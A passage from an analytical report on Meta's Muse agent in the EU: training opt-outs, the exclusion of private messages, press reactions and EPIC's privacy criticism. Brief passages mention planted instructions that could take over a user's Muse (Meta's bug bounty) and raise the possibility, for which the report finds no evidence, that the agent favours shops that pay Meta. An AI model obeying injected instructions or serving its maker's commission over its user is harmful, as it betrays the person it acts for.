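Switching the setting off also covers earlier interactions, but only for future development. If Clara started using Muse on 7 December and switched the setting off in February, Meta would have to leave her December conversations out of later training. A model that Meta had finished training in January would keep whatever it had learned from them. The September launch post said that Americans could opt out, but not whether this covered what they had already typed.

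Clara also has to remember which Meta assistant she is using. Fried (2026) notes in *Meta's new motto* that some of the privacy protections Meta offers Muse users do not extend to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. If she asks Meta AI rather than Muse about Jonas's diet, different terms may apply.

Meta's advertising promise was also essentially the same in the EU and the US. Meta had made it to Americans first, so European regulators are unlikely to have been the reason for it. The promise is limited in both places because many online shops report their sales to Meta so that it can measure and target advertisements. If Muse buys Clara a gluten-free cookbook from such a shop, Meta's advertising systems could receive a record of the purchase from the shop, even if Muse sends them nothing.

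### The exclusion of private messages

Under the EU terms, Meta does not train on interactions containing private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages. If Clara leaves the training setting on and Muse arranges her dinner, Jonas's reply is therefore kept out of the training data. Nothing in Meta's September launch post would have excluded it.

It is less clear how much of the rest of the conversation Meta must also keep out of training. If an "interaction" is a whole conversation, Meta has to exclude Clara's original request too, because it belongs to the same conversation as Jonas's email. If an interaction is a single exchange, Meta can train on the request and has to exclude only the part with the email. The first reading protects Jonas better, since Clara and Muse will probably keep discussing his answer after Muse has read it.

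Meta also has to recognise a private message when Muse reads one. This is fairly easy with a connector, because the software has a record of fetching mail and can mark the conversation. Lellouche, who tested Muse for the French technology site Numerama, lists access to emails, iMessage and WhatsApp without connectors as one of Meta's advantages. Muse probably gets this access through programs on the user's computer, such as the Mac version. Meta would then need another way to tell that the text on the screen came from a friend and not a news site.

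An older Meta policy suggests that the exclusion was a real change. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) said the company did not train on private messages unless someone in the chat chose to share them with its AI. On 27 March 2026 Meta added a clarification that it may train on "messages that people choose to share with our AI features". One person could therefore make other people's messages in the chat available for training.

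That policy was written for Meta AI, which usually sees a private message because someone has deliberately shared it. A mailbox connector shares thousands at once. Meta could have argued that Clara chose to share all of them by connecting her mailbox, and in October its spokesperson used similar language when speaking to Time about the notes Muse keeps on other people. The December promise, as GeekRadar reports it, has no exception for messages that a user chooses to share, so Clara can let Muse read Jonas's email without making it available for training.

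European regulators probably caused this change. The DPC did not name the companies that had agreed to drop such training, so the link to Meta is an inference, but the American launch post supports it. The post's privacy section included promises as small as being able to tell Muse to forget something, but it did not mention excluding private messages. That would have been among the strongest promises in the section, so Meta would probably have included it if it had already made the decision in September.

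Meta could also have made the change for commercial reasons, but these do not explain why the promise appeared at the EU launch. They apply at least as strongly in the United States, where Muse had most of its users. Fried describes privacy as the centre of Meta's new AI strategy, because people will not give an agent access to their email and finances unless they trust its maker. In August Zuckerberg had promised a "fully private mode for personal agents" that even Meta could not see into.

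GeekRadar does not say whether the exclusion also covers users outside Europe. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* describes the companies' commitments to the DPC as covering training in Europe, which makes a Europe-only exclusion more likely than a worldwide one. But Meta may have changed the American terms between September and December. If it did so after the talks with the DPC began, the regulator may have improved the terms for Americans too. If Americans had the same protection from the start, in some less prominent document, the DPC may have changed very little about Muse.

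The exclusion does not stop Muse from reading Jonas's email or keeping notes on him, and it is unclear whether the European version has the same note-keeping instructions that Time had found. On the available evidence, the wait changed what Meta may do with a private message after Muse has read it, but left Muse's reading of messages largely unchanged.

### The first French reports

Lellouche's headline calls Muse the agent that is impressing the United States. Numerama published the article within a minute of Meta's announcement, so Lellouche must have tried Muse before it officially opened in France. The test is better evidence of what Muse can do than of how well it works with French services, several of which were not yet connected.

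Muse's ability to operate applications on a user's computer, which Lellouche counts as an advantage, is also a privacy problem. If Muse accesses Clara's messages this way, she may not be able to let it read them but forbid it to send any, as she can with a connector. In the EU announcement, as Hutchinson quotes it, Meta tells users, "You choose what it can access". That addresses the problem well for the mailbox she connected, but less well for a messaging application that happens to be open on the same computer.

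Cattafesta was more sarcastic. The article opens by announcing that the great day has come for readers who have always dreamed of giving Meta their bank card and mailbox. It also describes Muse's start as promising, citing analytics company Apptopia's estimate of 2.8 million downloads worldwide in the first twelve days. Downloads show that people were curious about Muse, but they give little evidence of whether it did their errands correctly.

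### The privacy criticism and Meta's answers

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticised Muse on 2 October, about two months before it reached the EU. In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, senior counsel Calli Schroeder wrote that Meta marketed Muse to "collect as much data as possible", but showed those words crossed out and replaced with a line about assisting users. Schroeder reported that many people suspected Muse was another way for Meta to gather personal data.

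Meta's promises about access and advertising were already a reasonable reply to the suspicion that Muse exists to target advertisements. They did less to answer the charge of mass collection, because an agent that reads mailboxes collects a lot of data whatever its maker does with it afterwards. Training was also on by default, and a company that wanted as little data as possible would have left it off.

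Schroeder also objects to the word "agent", which may suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest. A human agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, often has that duty by law. This could matter for Muse because Meta expects to earn a fee on transactions. If two shops sell the same bicycle helmet and only one pays Meta, Clara's interest and Meta's are not quite the same. There is no evidence that Muse favours shops that pay, but the promise about advertising would not prevent it, because Meta can earn a commission without showing an advertisement.

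Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director and a colleague of Schroeder's, described a different problem to Fried. He said that confidential processing does not solve the problem of "pushing embedded surveillance systems out into the world". He was talking about Meta's devices with cameras and microphones, not about Muse, but the criticism will apply to Muse more directly once it runs on the glasses. Meta was preparing a private processing option for the glasses, which would limit who can see a recording. A stranger recorded on a tram would still have had no say in being recorded, much like Jonas with his email.

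Meta responds partly with engineering to Hutchinson's point about users who do not understand the controls. Sheasha admits that when Meta's staff first let Muse work unattended in their own inboxes, it "didn't always work out as planned", and says that the safety systems should make mistakes rarer and less harmful. Meta also pays up to $130,000 to anyone who shows that a planted instruction can take over one user's Muse. These measures help against attackers and some of Muse's own errors, but they would not have helped the man whose belongings Muse sold on Facebook Marketplace, because he had authorised the sale without realising it.

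Meta's EU launch announcement also oversimplified where users' data is kept. It told users that their information and logins are "kept there, not in Meta's other services", where "there" means their own virtual computer. For logins, that matches Meta's technical description. But training was on by default, and Meta cannot train a model on Clara's conversations without using them outside her virtual computer. A user who read only the announcement's description of the virtual computer might reasonably conclude that there was no training to turn off.

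Fried thinks years of data collection have damaged trust in Meta, and that only a new record of behaviour can restore it. The Muse Confidential VM would help more than further promises, but in December the help page that GeekRadar cites still gave the default training setting for the standard version, which most European users were probably running.

GeekRadar's launch-day report mentions no new action by a European regulator and no complaint from a consumer group, but this is little evidence of how regulators or consumer groups will respond. The DPC would need to see what goes into the training data to check whether Meta keeps its promise on private messages, and users can't see that from the settings page.
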